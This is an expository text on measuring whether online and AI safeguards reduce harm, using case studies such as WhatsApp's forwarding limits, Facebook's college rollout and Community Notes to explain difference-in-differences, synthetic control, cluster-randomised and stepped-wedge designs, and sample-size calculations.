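WhatsApp's limit on forwarding is an older case, and its results are even harder to interpret. In the spring and early summer of 2018, rumours about child abductors spread on the service in India. They contributed to the deaths of roughly a dozen people in mob violence between May and July, according to Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute. On 19 July, WhatsApp (2018) announced a test that would let users in India forward a message to five chats at once, and users everywhere else to 20. On 21 January 2019, it extended the five-chat limit worldwide.

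India was an obvious place to start, but almost every reason for choosing it makes the result hard to interpret. The killings had just surged, so a quieter period was likely to follow. The government was threatening to sue. WhatsApp also said that people in India forwarded more messages, photos and videos than people in any other country (Owen, 2019), so a limit on forwarding would affect more messages there than elsewhere.

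When WhatsApp extended the limit worldwide, it announced that the test had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world" but gave no percentage. Engadget's *WhatsApp limits forwarding worldwide to fight hoaxes and rumors* noted that the company had not said whether the Indian limit had worked. A spokesperson said that forwarded messages had fallen by 25% during the trial period, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. That would place the fall between July 2018 and January 2019, when most of the world had a limit of 20.

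Fifteen months later, The Jakarta Post (2020) attributed the same 25% fall in forwards to the worldwide limit of five that began in January 2019, which would place the fall after the trial had ended. The Next Web described the Indian limit and its later extension together and wrote that "this change" had reduced forwards by 25% "at that time". Readers could therefore attribute the fall to a limit of 20, a limit of five, or some mixture of the two.

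The spokesperson's version is the earliest and probably the most reliable, but it is still ambiguous. If India produced half of the world's forwards, a worldwide fall of 25% could mean that forwarding fell by a quarter everywhere, or that it halved in India and did not change elsewhere. In the second case, the limit of 20 would have had no effect, and the only evidence for a worldwide limit of five would come from India.

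Even a precise figure for forwards would be a poor measure of misinformation. People forward jokes, prayers and family photos as well as rumours, and WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages to see which kind declined. A rumour can also still spread widely under the limit. If everyone who receives a message forwards it to the maximum number of new chats, it passes a million chats in five rounds with a limit of 20 and in nine rounds with a limit of five. The lower limit slows the spread, which helps if the police or fact-checkers use the extra time, but it doesn't stop a message that people are determined to share.

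Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil and at MIT reached a similar conclusion from public WhatsApp groups about politics. According to the Indian news site The Wire, they followed groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections, including more than 5,800 groups in India with over 360,000 users. About 80% of the images lasted no more than two days, long enough to reach more than half of the users in India's public groups. The researchers found that WhatsApp's limits could delay the spread of information but were "ineffective in blocking" misinformation campaigns. The limit may have worked better against the kidnapping rumours that prompted it, because those might travel through family and village chats rather than public groups with professional campaigners.

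The evidence linking the limit to less violence is even weaker. Lynchings are rare enough that a few months without one could be luck, and the advertisements, forward labels and government pressure all came at about the same time as the limit. If the killings did decline, we couldn't tell from the 25% figure how much of the decline was due to fewer forwards.

### When a before-and-after figure is good evidence

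Before-and-after figures can still be useful. In April 2020, WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limit again. Users could now forward a "highly forwarded" message (one already forwarded more than five times) to only one chat at a time, down from five. Within about two weeks, the company reported a 70% drop in such messages. The pandemic was changing what people shared that month, but it is hard to think of anything else that would remove 70% of these messages so suddenly. The size of the drop is also plausible, because if people had been sending each message to all five permitted chats, a limit of one would cut the copies by 80%. The figure is therefore convincing evidence that the limit reduced forwarding, though not that it reduced false beliefs or violence.

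An analyst can check whether a drop is unusually large by calculating the same before-and-after change for earlier months in which nothing launched. A 60% fall in exposure to bad actors in Canada in the month after Face Check arrived would be very unlikely to be ordinary variation if exposure had never moved by more than 15% from one month to the next, but it would be much weaker evidence of an effect if exposure had often moved by 50%.

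How a safeguard works also suggests where the drop should appear. Face Check is compulsory for new users, so the early fall in exposure should come mostly from scammers with accounts created after the launch. An equal fall in exposure to scammers with older accounts would suggest that better scam detection was responsible. Scammers who joined before the launch could carry on until Tinder banned them, so total exposure might fall over weeks, and a gradual decline wouldn't count against the feature.

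Match Group can run a further check because Face Check reached Colombia and Canada months before California. If exposure in each market was steady until Face Check launched there and fell soon afterward, a single worldwide upgrade to bot detection could not explain all of the falls. Match Group could show whether this happened by publishing monthly exposure for each market with the launch dates marked. Including markets still waiting for Face Check would allow difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in those markets from the change in the launch markets over the same months.

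## Comparing launched regions with waiting regions over time

Suppose a chatbot company launches a crisis classifier in some countries, and harmful incidents there fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 conversations. Over the same months, they fall from 40 to 32 in countries still waiting for the classifier. If incidents in the launched countries would also have fallen by 8 without it, they would have ended at 42. The classifier then prevented 12 incidents per 100,000 conversations, or about 29% of the 42. The company could truthfully announce a 40% fall in the launched countries, but that figure would include the fall that would have happened anyway.

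### What the calculation assumes

In the notation used earlier, where D is 1 for launched regions and 0 for waiting ones, the difference-in-differences estimate is

DiD = (E[Y_after | D = 1] − E[Y_before | D = 1]) − (E[Y_after | D = 0] − E[Y_before | D = 0]).

With the numbers above, this is (30 − 50) − (32 − 40), or −12. To see when it equals the safeguard's effect, add and subtract E[Y_after(0) | D = 1], the level the launched regions would have reached without the safeguard:

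Difference-in-differences (DiD) takes the average change in an outcome Y in launched regions (D = 1) and subtracts the average change in waiting regions (D = 0) over the same period. If Y(1) is the outcome with the launch and Y(0) is the outcome without it, then DiD = E[Y_after(1) − Y_after(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 1] − E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 0]). The first term is the launch's average effect in the launched regions. The term in parentheses is the difference between how much the outcome would have changed in launched regions without the launch and how much it changed in waiting regions. DiD equals the launch's effect only if that difference is zero.

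The first term is the effect in the launched regions. The large bracket is how much the two groups' trends would have differed if nobody had received the safeguard. Economists call the assumption that this bracket is zero "parallel trends".

The parallel trends assumption is easier to satisfy than the assumption behind a simple comparison of levels. Launched countries may have younger users or stricter police without biasing the comparison, as long as these differences affect harm equally before and after the launch. But a difference that grows or shrinks will bias it. If teenagers in English-speaking countries are taking up chatbots faster than teenagers elsewhere, and English-speaking countries launch first, the trends will diverge with or without a safeguard.

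The algebra also requires that the safeguard had no effect before it launched, as *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) states. Announcements can violate this assumption. Meta previewed its parental controls months before their planned launch, and a worried parent who read this might have restricted a teenager's account immediately. Harm would then fall before the launch, making the baseline too low and the controls seem less effective than they were.

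### The choice of scale

The estimate of −12 is correct only if, without the classifier, incidents would have fallen by the same number in both groups. It is just as reasonable to assume that they would have fallen by the same percentage. Incidents fell by 20% in the waiting countries, so on this assumption they would have fallen from 50 to 40 in the launched countries without the classifier. They actually fell to 30, which is 25% lower, so the classifier prevented 10 incidents rather than 12.

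This gap is small, but the choice of scale can reverse a result. If the launched countries had ended at 41 incidents, the classifier would appear to have prevented one incident on the additive scale (41 against an expected 42) but caused one on the proportional scale (41 against an expected 40).

When two groups start at different levels and harm is changing, their trends can't be parallel on both scales. Eckles (2023) makes this point in *thefacebook and mental health trends* and concludes that a comparison is most credible when the groups had similar levels of harm before the launch, because the scale then hardly matters. He adds that an estimated effect about as large as the initial gap "should perhaps be humbling". In the example, the initial gap is 10 and the estimated effect is 12.

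Past data can help a company choose between comparing absolute changes and comparing percentage changes. Suppose that in the previous year incidents fell from 60 to 50 in the countries that later launched and from 48 to 40 in the others. Both falls are one-sixth, so percentages fit this history better. The likely causes of the change matter too. A better underlying model might prevent the same share of incidents everywhere, which also favours percentages. A company should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish both comparisons.

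### What earlier trends can show

Analysts usually check for parallel trends with an event-study plot. For each month, they take the gap between launched and waiting regions and subtract the gap in the last month before launch, which was 10 in the example. If the gaps in the three months before that were 9, 11 and 10, the plot shows −1, 1 and 0, close to the flat line that parallel trends would produce. After the launch, the gap is 30 − 32, or −2, so the plot drops to −12.

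The plot makes some of the problems described earlier easy to see. If a company launched in certain countries because harm there had just spiked, the month of the spike becomes the baseline, and the months before it all appear well below zero. A reader can see that harm was unusually high just before launch and was likely to fall anyway.

A flat line before launch still doesn't prove the assumption, which is about what would have happened after launch without the safeguard. If a new law takes effect in the launched countries in the same month as the safeguard, its effect won't appear in the earlier data. The plot may also be too noisy to show a drift. If each point has a margin of error of 5 incidents, a gap closing by one incident a month could go unnoticed over the four months before launch. Another year at that rate would close the gap by 12 incidents, which is the whole apparent effect.

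### Regions that launch one after another

Most safeguards reach regions in several waves. The usual analysis is a single regression with a baseline for each region, a shift for each period that all regions share, and one effect of having launched. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the estimated effect is a weighted average of many comparisons between pairs of groups. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) explains that late regions serve as the comparison for early ones until the late regions launch, and early regions then serve as the comparison for late ones.

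Using early regions in this way gives misleading results if the safeguard's effect is still growing there. Suppose two equally large groups of regions would both have stayed at 50 incidents without the safeguard. The safeguard prevents 2 incidents in its first period and 6 in its second, perhaps because the company keeps improving it.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early regions (launch in period 2) | 50 | 48 | 44 |
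| Late regions (launch in period 3) | 50 | 50 | 48 |

Between periods 1 and 2, incidents fall by 2 in the early regions and stay level in the late ones, which gives the correct effect of −2. Between periods 2 and 3, they fall by 2 in the late regions and by 4 in the early ones. Subtracting the early change from the late one gives +2, as if the safeguard had increased incidents in the late regions. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight here, so its estimate is zero, even though the safeguard reduced incidents everywhere it launched. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) sets out the general result that this regression isn't reliable when launch dates and effects both vary.

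Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) avoids the problem by estimating a separate effect for each launch group g in each period t:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | launched in g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not launched by t].

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and g − 1 is the last period before the group launched. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the comparison group contains only regions still waiting in period t, so a region that has already launched is never used as a comparison. The analyst then averages the separate effects, for example by time since launch. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) describes this method alongside two others in its study of software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times.

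If the example had a third group of regions that stayed at 50 and never launched, the method would recover all three effects, which are −2 and −6 for the early regions and −2 for the late ones, an average of about −3.3. Without that group, it can estimate only the early regions' effect in period 2, because every region has launched by period 3. In both cases, the method needs parallel trends.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

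Facebook's early expansion is one of the most informative staged rollouts on record, although it involved a product rather than a safeguard. The site began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges over the next two and a half years, admitting only people with a college email address. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the order in which colleges gained access to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

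Researchers collected launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them with 17 waves of a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner revealed only the semester of each launch, which left four launch groups. The researchers combined questions about symptoms, diagnoses and treatment into an index of poor mental health. After Facebook arrived, the index rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.033 and a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 in every 100 students.

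Several features made this rollout unusually useful. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had about 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, so low take-up did not dilute the effect, as it would for a parental alert that few families have set up. Early Facebook mostly connected students within one college, which limited its influence on colleges still waiting. The survey was independent of Facebook, measured symptoms rather than clicks, and had used the same questions for years before the launch.

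But the order of launch was far from random. Facebook had limited servers, wanted to seem exclusive and tried to maintain a high share of users who knew each other offline. It launched first at selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues found no visible difference in trends before the launches. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, replied that the margins of error in those earlier periods were wide enough to hide a good deal of bias.

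His main objection is that the result depends on the first and last launch groups, whose mental health initially differed by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, and is no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the last group also makes the result insignificant. The finding therefore relies on the assumption that mental health at places like Harvard and Duke would otherwise have changed by the same amount as at a range of community colleges.

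Braghieri and colleagues answered that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, since those students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles accepted this as a point about the average effect, but he was asking whether the study had found a credible effect for any group of colleges. He argued that if the first group had a higher underlying risk of mental illness, that was one more reason to doubt parallel trends. The difference between the two estimates is also small enough to be due to chance.

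The researchers also compared students within the same college, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. In the same survey wave, a final-year student may have had Facebook for three semesters and a first-year for one. After adjustment for age and year of study, students with longer exposure had worse mental health. This comparison has its own weaknesses, but a difference in trends between colleges cannot explain the result. Together, the results make it more likely than not that early Facebook caused some harm, though the size of that harm is quite uncertain.

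The study is also a real example of the staggered-launch problem. In its event-study plot, the usual regression shows a fairly flat effect after launch, but four newer methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, show a growing one. The newer methods could estimate the effect for only two semesters after the launch semester, because after that no college was still waiting.

### Community Notes on X

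Community Notes is closer to an AI safeguard because it is meant to reduce harm from false information. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears under the post if raters with different perspectives find it helpful. After a pilot, notes became visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December.

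Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, studied about 30,000 English-language posts from July 2021 to April 2023. They compared groups of posts rather than countries. The treated group was misleading posts with a note rated helpful enough to display, and the comparison group was posts that someone had called misleading but whose notes never qualified for display. They analyzed retweets on a proportional scale, which suits them because a few posts get far more retweets than the rest.

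After the American launch, retweets of posts with qualifying notes fell by 35.5% relative to the comparison group. Chuai and colleagues then repeated the calculation with posts that contributors had judged accurate. These posts displayed no notes, so the feature should not have affected them, yet their retweets fell by 39.5%. Something other than the displayed notes was evidently changing how posts spread. When they used the accurate posts as the comparison group, they found no statistically significant effect.

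A simple before-and-after count would also have been misleading. Retweets of all fact-checked posts dropped sharply after the worldwide launch, but the number of contributors had grown more than 24-fold, and they had begun to check a wider range of authors. Among authors whose posts had received notes both before and after the expansion, the drop disappeared. Elon Musk also bought the company three weeks after the American launch, but adjusting for the takeover did not change the results.

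X's public data on every note made these checks possible, and few companies publish anything comparable about their safeguards. The notes could still have had an effect. Measured against accurate posts, the study's estimate works out to about 17% fewer retweets, with a plausible range from 41% fewer to 17% more. During the American phase, the study also counted retweets worldwide, including those from countries where nobody could see the notes. X could have made a sharper comparison by tracking the same posts among American and foreign users during those nine weeks.

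Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement about Community Notes. In the company's randomised test, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), another study by Chuai's group, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found a 61% reduction in spread once a note appeared. But notes took more than two days on average to appear, and a typical post gets half its views within 80 minutes. If 90% of retweets come before the note, a 61% cut in the rest lowers the total by only about 6%.

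### When the comparison group changes too

Difference-in-differences gives the wrong answer if something else changes the number of incidents in only the waiting regions. In the chatbot example, incidents in the waiting countries fell from 40 to 32. If a new law on rival chatbots there caused 5 of the 8, incidents would have fallen by only 3 without it. The launched countries would then have ended at 47 without the classifier, rather than 42, so the classifier prevented 17 incidents, not 12. A law that reduced incidents in only the launched countries would make the classifier look better than it is.

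Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) had to deal with such laws in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They studied whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw people to the discussion site Reddit or keep them away. Google bars the summaries from citing sexually explicit material, so adult communities could serve as the comparison group for general ones. The study covers 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and treats Google's international expansion of AI Overviews in August 2024 as the launch.

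Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in adult ones. The estimated effect is 12.6 extra comments a day, or 12% of the general communities' earlier average. Comparing proportional changes instead gives about 22%. More than a quarter of the 12.6 comes from the decline in adult communities. If age-verification laws for adult material caused that decline, it should not count toward the effect of the summaries, which would then be about 9 comments a day.

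Zhang and colleagues argue that the American laws did not cause the decline. These laws generally cover sites where at least a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, and adult posts are, by a rough estimate, 5% of Reddit's total. People shut out of pornography sites may also have moved to Reddit's adult communities, which would make the 12% figure too low. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish what did cause the decline.

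The age checks that Reddit began in Britain on 25 July 2025, under the country's Online Safety Act, are harder to dismiss. Only the last week of the main study falls after that date, so they have little effect on the 12% estimate. But the researchers extended their data to December to study AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which launched worldwide that August, and the British checks were in force for that whole period. If the checks reduced comments in adult communities, general communities would look better by comparison, and the study would understate the loss caused by AI Mode. The data record activity by community, not by country, so the researchers could not exclude British users.

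The study's other checks gave mixed results. The researchers pretended that the launch had happened on each of three earlier dates, such as the day Reddit's shares began trading, and found no false effect on comments. But they also calculated that the result for comments would stop being statistically significant if trends diverged after the launch by more than 30% of the largest divergence seen before it, which is not a wide margin.

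For a safeguard, a company could list every relevant law and product change by region and month, and publish the estimate with and without the affected regions. But excluding those regions may leave only a few waiting regions, none of them much like the launched one.

### Synthetic control

Synthetic control combines several waiting regions to match the launched region more closely than a single waiting region would. It is most useful when a safeguard has launched in only one country or state and good records go back long before the launch.

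The analyst starts by listing waiting regions that neither the safeguard nor a similar change has affected. A computer then gives each one a weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the computer picks those that make the mix follow the launched region's past as closely as possible. In symbols, it chooses the weights w_j that minimise

Σ_t (Y_launched,t − Σ_j w_j Y_j,t)²,

where t runs over the periods before launch and j over the waiting regions.

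Suppose the launched region had 50, 46 and 48 incidents in the three quarters before launch. Of the two waiting regions, A had 60, 52 and 56, and B had 40 in every quarter. Neither matches the launched region well alone, but their average is exactly 50, 46 and 48. In the quarter after launch, A has 50 incidents and B has 38, which average 44. If the launched region has 33, the estimated effect is −11, a quarter of the 44 incidents expected without the launch. A real analysis would need a much longer history.

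Placebo tests show whether a gap of 11 is unusual. The analyst pretends that each waiting region launched on the same date, builds a synthetic version of it from the other waiting regions, and records the gap between the two. Some regions are hard to match even before the launch date, so analysts usually divide the typical gap after that date by the typical gap before it. If the launched region has the largest ratio of 20 regions, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in 20. With only four waiting regions, that chance can't be lower than one in five, which is weak evidence however large the effect.

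The method fails when no mix of waiting regions resembles the launched region. A weighted average can never exceed its highest member, so no mix of other countries could have matched India's rate of forwarding on WhatsApp, which was the highest of any country. The method is also unreliable when the history is short. With 30 waiting regions and six months of data, a computer can nearly always find weights that fit the past well, but much of that fit comes from matching random noise and does not last after launch. Events in the waiting regions can also distort the comparison. If a new law cuts incidents by 10 in region A, which has half the weight, the synthetic region's count falls by 5, and the safeguard looks less effective than it is.

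The "one time in 20" figure is a true probability only if each of the 20 regions was equally likely to launch first, which a company could ensure by drawing lots for the order.

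## Randomising the order of regions, and how many regions are needed

If a company draws lots to decide which regions launch first, the launch order doesn't depend on anything else that affects harm. Suppose four regions would have 6, 8, 12 and 14 incidents per 100,000 conversations next quarter without the safeguard, and the company can launch in two. If it picks the two worst regions, their average would be 13 against 7 in the others, so a safeguard that does nothing would appear to add 6 incidents. A lottery would give each of the six possible pairs the same chance. The gap between the launched and waiting averages would then be −6, −2, 0, 0, 2 or 6, which average zero.

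But zero is the average gap over all possible draws, and the company makes only one. One time in three, that draw will produce a gap of 6 in one direction or the other. A gap that large would be rare with forty regions. With four, the company can do better by matching similar regions, here 6 with 8 and 12 with 14, and tossing a coin within each pair. The gap can then be at most 2.

A lottery can include only regions where the company is ready to launch. If Italian law blocks a feature until spring, Italy can't be drawn for a January launch. The company must also make some regions wait for a safeguard they could already have, which raises both ethical and commercial questions.

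### Google's geographic experiments

An experiment that randomly assigns whole groups, or clusters, is called a cluster-randomised trial. The closest commercial model for a regional rollout is Google's method of measuring advertising. Vaver and Koehler, in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, describe dividing a country into areas, such as the 210 television markets of the United States, and randomly choosing the areas where an advertiser's campaign will change. In one test, an advertiser showed its search ads in half the areas for several weeks. Google's ordinary reports put the cost of a click at $2.40, but each additional click cost $3, because about one in five paid clicks replaced a free one. A count of the scammers Tinder's face scan turned away could overstate the scan's effect in the same way, since Tinder's other checks might have caught some of them.

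Areas differ greatly in size, which makes a simple lottery risky. In one real case in *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments* (Chen, Longfils and Remy, 2021), about 20% of the areas brought in 80% of the revenue. Vaver and Koehler found that grouping areas by size before the draw narrowed the margin of error by 10% or more. Chen, Longfils and Remy go further by pairing areas with similar sales histories and tossing a coin to decide which area in each pair gets the ads. They draw again if the result is badly unbalanced, for example if nearly all the larger areas got the ads. They recommend at least ten pairs.

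The largest areas are the hardest to match. In a simulation with 100 areas, dropping five of the fifty pairs cut the error almost in half, but an experiment that leaves out the biggest markets can't show what happens there. *Supergeo Design* (Chen, Doudchenko and colleagues, 2023) proposes merging several smaller regions into one that matches a large region. This could match India's number of users but, as with synthetic control, not its unusually high rate of forwarding on WhatsApp.

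Unlike most safeguard rollouts, Google's experiments can also draw on many areas within one country, which mostly share a language and national laws. Wang and Vaver acknowledge in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework* (2017) that Google's original method works less well, or not at all, in smaller countries with few areas. A company that launches a safeguard country by country has the same problem.

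### Launching everywhere in a random order

A company that wants every region to have the safeguard eventually can use a stepped-wedge design, in which all regions start without it and get it at randomly assigned times. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* reports a simple example with ten hospitals. After 24 weeks of baseline measurements, one more hospital switched to a new way of reviewing antibiotic prescriptions every two weeks, in random order, until all ten had it. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* sets out a plan to introduce an AI tool for reading X-rays across Brazil in the same way, with cities in place of hospitals. An AI company could launch a crisis alert on a similar schedule.

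Random order alone does not prevent a misleading analysis, because launched regions always contribute more data from later dates. Suppose a safeguard does nothing, but incidents in every region fall from 50 to 47, 44 and 41 over four periods for other reasons. Three regions launch the safeguard one at a time, in periods 2, 3 and 4.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
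| First region | 50 | **47** | **44** | **41** |
| Second region | 50 | 47 | **44** | **41** |
| Third region | 50 | 47 | 44 | **41** |

The bold figures, from after each launch, average 43, and the others average 48, so the safeguard seems to have cut incidents by 10%. It would seem to have done so whichever region went first. Comparing regions only within the same period correctly shows no difference.

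*How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) calls comparisons between regions in the same period "vertical" and before-and-after comparisons within a region "horizontal". Most analyses combine the two in one statistical model that includes a term for each period. Combining them uses more of the data but assumes the model describes the trend correctly, so the paper advises checking the result against the vertical comparisons alone. *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (2026) adds that analysts should adjust for calendar time even if the trend is not statistically significant. With few regions, a trend can distort the result yet be too uncertain to pass a significance test.

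The adjustment also depends on randomising the order. Hargreaves and colleagues criticised a planned study in which four hospital wards would introduce a pneumonia programme in order of expected patient numbers. If the busiest wards go first and their patients' length of stay was already changing at a different rate from that in the other wards, no model can separate that difference from the programme's effect. They considered the study closer to a before-and-after comparison than to a stepped-wedge trial. A company that launches a safeguard first where harm is worst has the same problem, however carefully it spaces the launches.

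A safeguard's effect can depend on the time since launch as well as on calendar time, and *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) distinguishes the two. An alert may prevent more harm in its sixth month as more parents link their accounts, or it may improve everywhere in June because the company updates the classifier. As with Facebook's spread through American colleges, long-term effects are hard to estimate because few regions are still waiting once the safeguard has been running elsewhere for a long time. Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw (2019), in *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a guide to reporting such trials, therefore ask researchers to state how they adjusted for time and whether the effect might have changed during the study.

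### Why more users do not replace regions

A company with a million users in each of eight regions may seem to have plenty of data. But users in one region share laws, schools, news and a language, so their outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of the total variation in an outcome that comes from differences between regions. If σ² is the total variance and m is the number of users per region, the variance of a region's average is

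σ² × [(1 − ρ)/m + ρ].

More users shrink the first term in the bracket towards zero but leave the second unchanged. Dividing the whole expression by σ²/m, the variance if users were independent, gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain that a cluster-randomised trial needs more people than one that randomises individuals, by a factor called the design effect. With a million users per region and an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.0001, the design effect is about 101, so each region provides as much information as about 9,900 independent users. With ten million users per region, that figure rises only to about 9,990, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10,000.

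Even small differences between regions can produce a value of 0.0001. If an average of 10% of users receive a harmful answer in a month, this value corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between regions, so most regions would have rates between 9.4% and 10.6%. Real countries could easily differ by more.

When the number of regions is fixed, some effects are too small to detect with any number of users. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) give a quick check in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*: the number of regions in each group must be larger than ρ, the intracluster correlation, multiplied by the number of people each group would need if individuals were randomised.

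One example is a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each group. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per group if the researchers could randomise individuals. Because they randomise teams, each group needs more than 385 × ρ teams. If ρ is 0.005, that threshold is 1.9, and 20 teams are plenty. If ρ is 0.07, which was also plausible, the threshold is 27. The trial then couldn't reliably detect a 10-point rise even with unlimited women per team, and the smallest rise it could detect would be 12 points.

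### Counting the launches that might have happened

Standard significance tests are unreliable when few regions have launched, even if many are waiting. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment with no effect and 100 untreated units. A common test, meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, did so 22% of the time with three treated units and 84% of the time with one. The test uses only the treated units to estimate how much they vary at random, and a single unit provides no information about that.

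Randomisation inference avoids the problem by using the lottery itself. Suppose a company draws three of eight regions to launch first. The number of ways to choose G₁ regions from G, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) sets out, is

G! / (G₁! × (G − G₁)!),

which is 56 here. If the safeguard had no effect in any region, each region would have had the same amount of harm whichever three had launched. An analyst can therefore calculate the gap between "launched" and "waiting" regions for all 56 possible draws. If the real draw shows the largest reduction of all, the one-sided p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018. This is the smallest value the test can give.

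With one launched region out of ten, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, which can never pass the usual 5% threshold. The choice of design changes the limit as well:

| Design | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 regions | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 8 regions | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4 of 8 regions | 70 | 0.014 |
| 4 matched pairs | 16 | 0.063 |
| 10 matched pairs | 1,024 | 0.001 |

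Matching eight regions into four pairs makes the groups more alike but leaves too few possible random assignments for the p-value to reach 5%, which is one reason to want ten pairs. A stepped-wedge launch of eight regions, one at a time, has 40,320 possible orders, so very small p-values are possible. But the company still has evidence from only eight regions, and a modest effect may not produce a small p-value.

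The effect in a single region is harder to test than the average effect across regions. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) considers eight states, one of which adopts a policy early and another late. There are 56 possible assignments for testing the average effect but only 7 for testing the effect in the early state during the early period, so an ordinary randomisation test of that effect can't give a p-value below 0.14. If a company holds a lottery among eight countries and then announces a success in Canada specifically, it has much weaker evidence for that claim than its overall result might suggest.

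The calculation tests whether the safeguard had no effect in any region, so a low p-value does not measure the size of the average effect. Like the placebo tests for synthetic control, it also requires that the treated regions were chosen at random. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that, contrary to common belief, randomisation tests are not exact when someone chose the treated groups or when those groups differ systematically from the rest. If lawyers picked the three launch countries, 1/56 is not the probability of getting the result by chance.

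### Detecting a rare harm

The most serious harms happen so seldom that even an experiment that randomised individuals would need an enormous number of users. Suppose a harm occurs once per 100,000 person-months, where one person-month is one user observed for one month, and a safeguard cuts the rate by 20%. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in Ethiopia, used the standard formula for comparing two rates. The observation time needed in each group is

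y = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₀ − λ₁)².

Here λ₀ and λ₁ are the rates without and with the safeguard. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, z₂ is 0.84. The rates are 0.00001 and 0.000008, so

y = 7.84 × 0.000018 / 0.000002² ≈ 35 million person-months per group.

This is almost six million users in each group for six months. The company would expect about 350 harmful events in the waiting group and 280 in the launched group, and it would have to find nearly all of them.

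Randomising regions raises the requirement, but multiplying 35 million by the design effect of 101 would be a mistake. With a harm this rare, ρ = 0.0001 would mean that the standard deviation between regions was about three times the average rate, which is implausibly large. Rutterford and colleagues recommend a different measure for event rates, the coefficient of variation k, which is the standard deviation between regions divided by the average rate. The number of regions needed in each group is then

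c = 1 + (z₁ + z₂)² × [(λ₀ + λ₁)/y + k²(λ₀² + λ₁²)] / (λ₀ − λ₁)²,

where y is now the observation time in each region.

If k is 0.25, regions typically differ from the average by about a quarter. With a million users in each region for six months, the company then needs 27 regions per group, or 54 in all. With ten million users in each, it still needs 22 per group. If k is only 0.1, it needs 11 per group with a million users in each region and 5 with ten million. Measuring harm in each region before the launch and adjusting for it can reduce the unexplained variation, so a long baseline may help more than millions of extra users.

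A trial can be inconclusive even when the harm is much more common than this. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that randomly gave about half of 103 clinicians an AI assistant. Treatment failed within two weeks for about 2% of the 9,691 patients, thousands of times the rate of the harm in the example. After adjustment, the assistant's estimated effect ranged from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, so the trial could neither confirm a useful benefit nor rule one out.

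### Getting more out of few regions

A company could randomise many more cities or districts than countries, and comparing places within one country also removes differences in national law. But people travel and search across boundaries, so the safeguard can affect areas still waiting for it. Vaver and Koehler consider postal codes generally too small for advertising experiments. *Randomized Experimental Design via Geographic Clustering* (2016) describes using the movements of Google Search users to draw boundaries that fewer people cross. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that Facebook randomised commuting zones in a test of job listings, since people mostly look for work near home.

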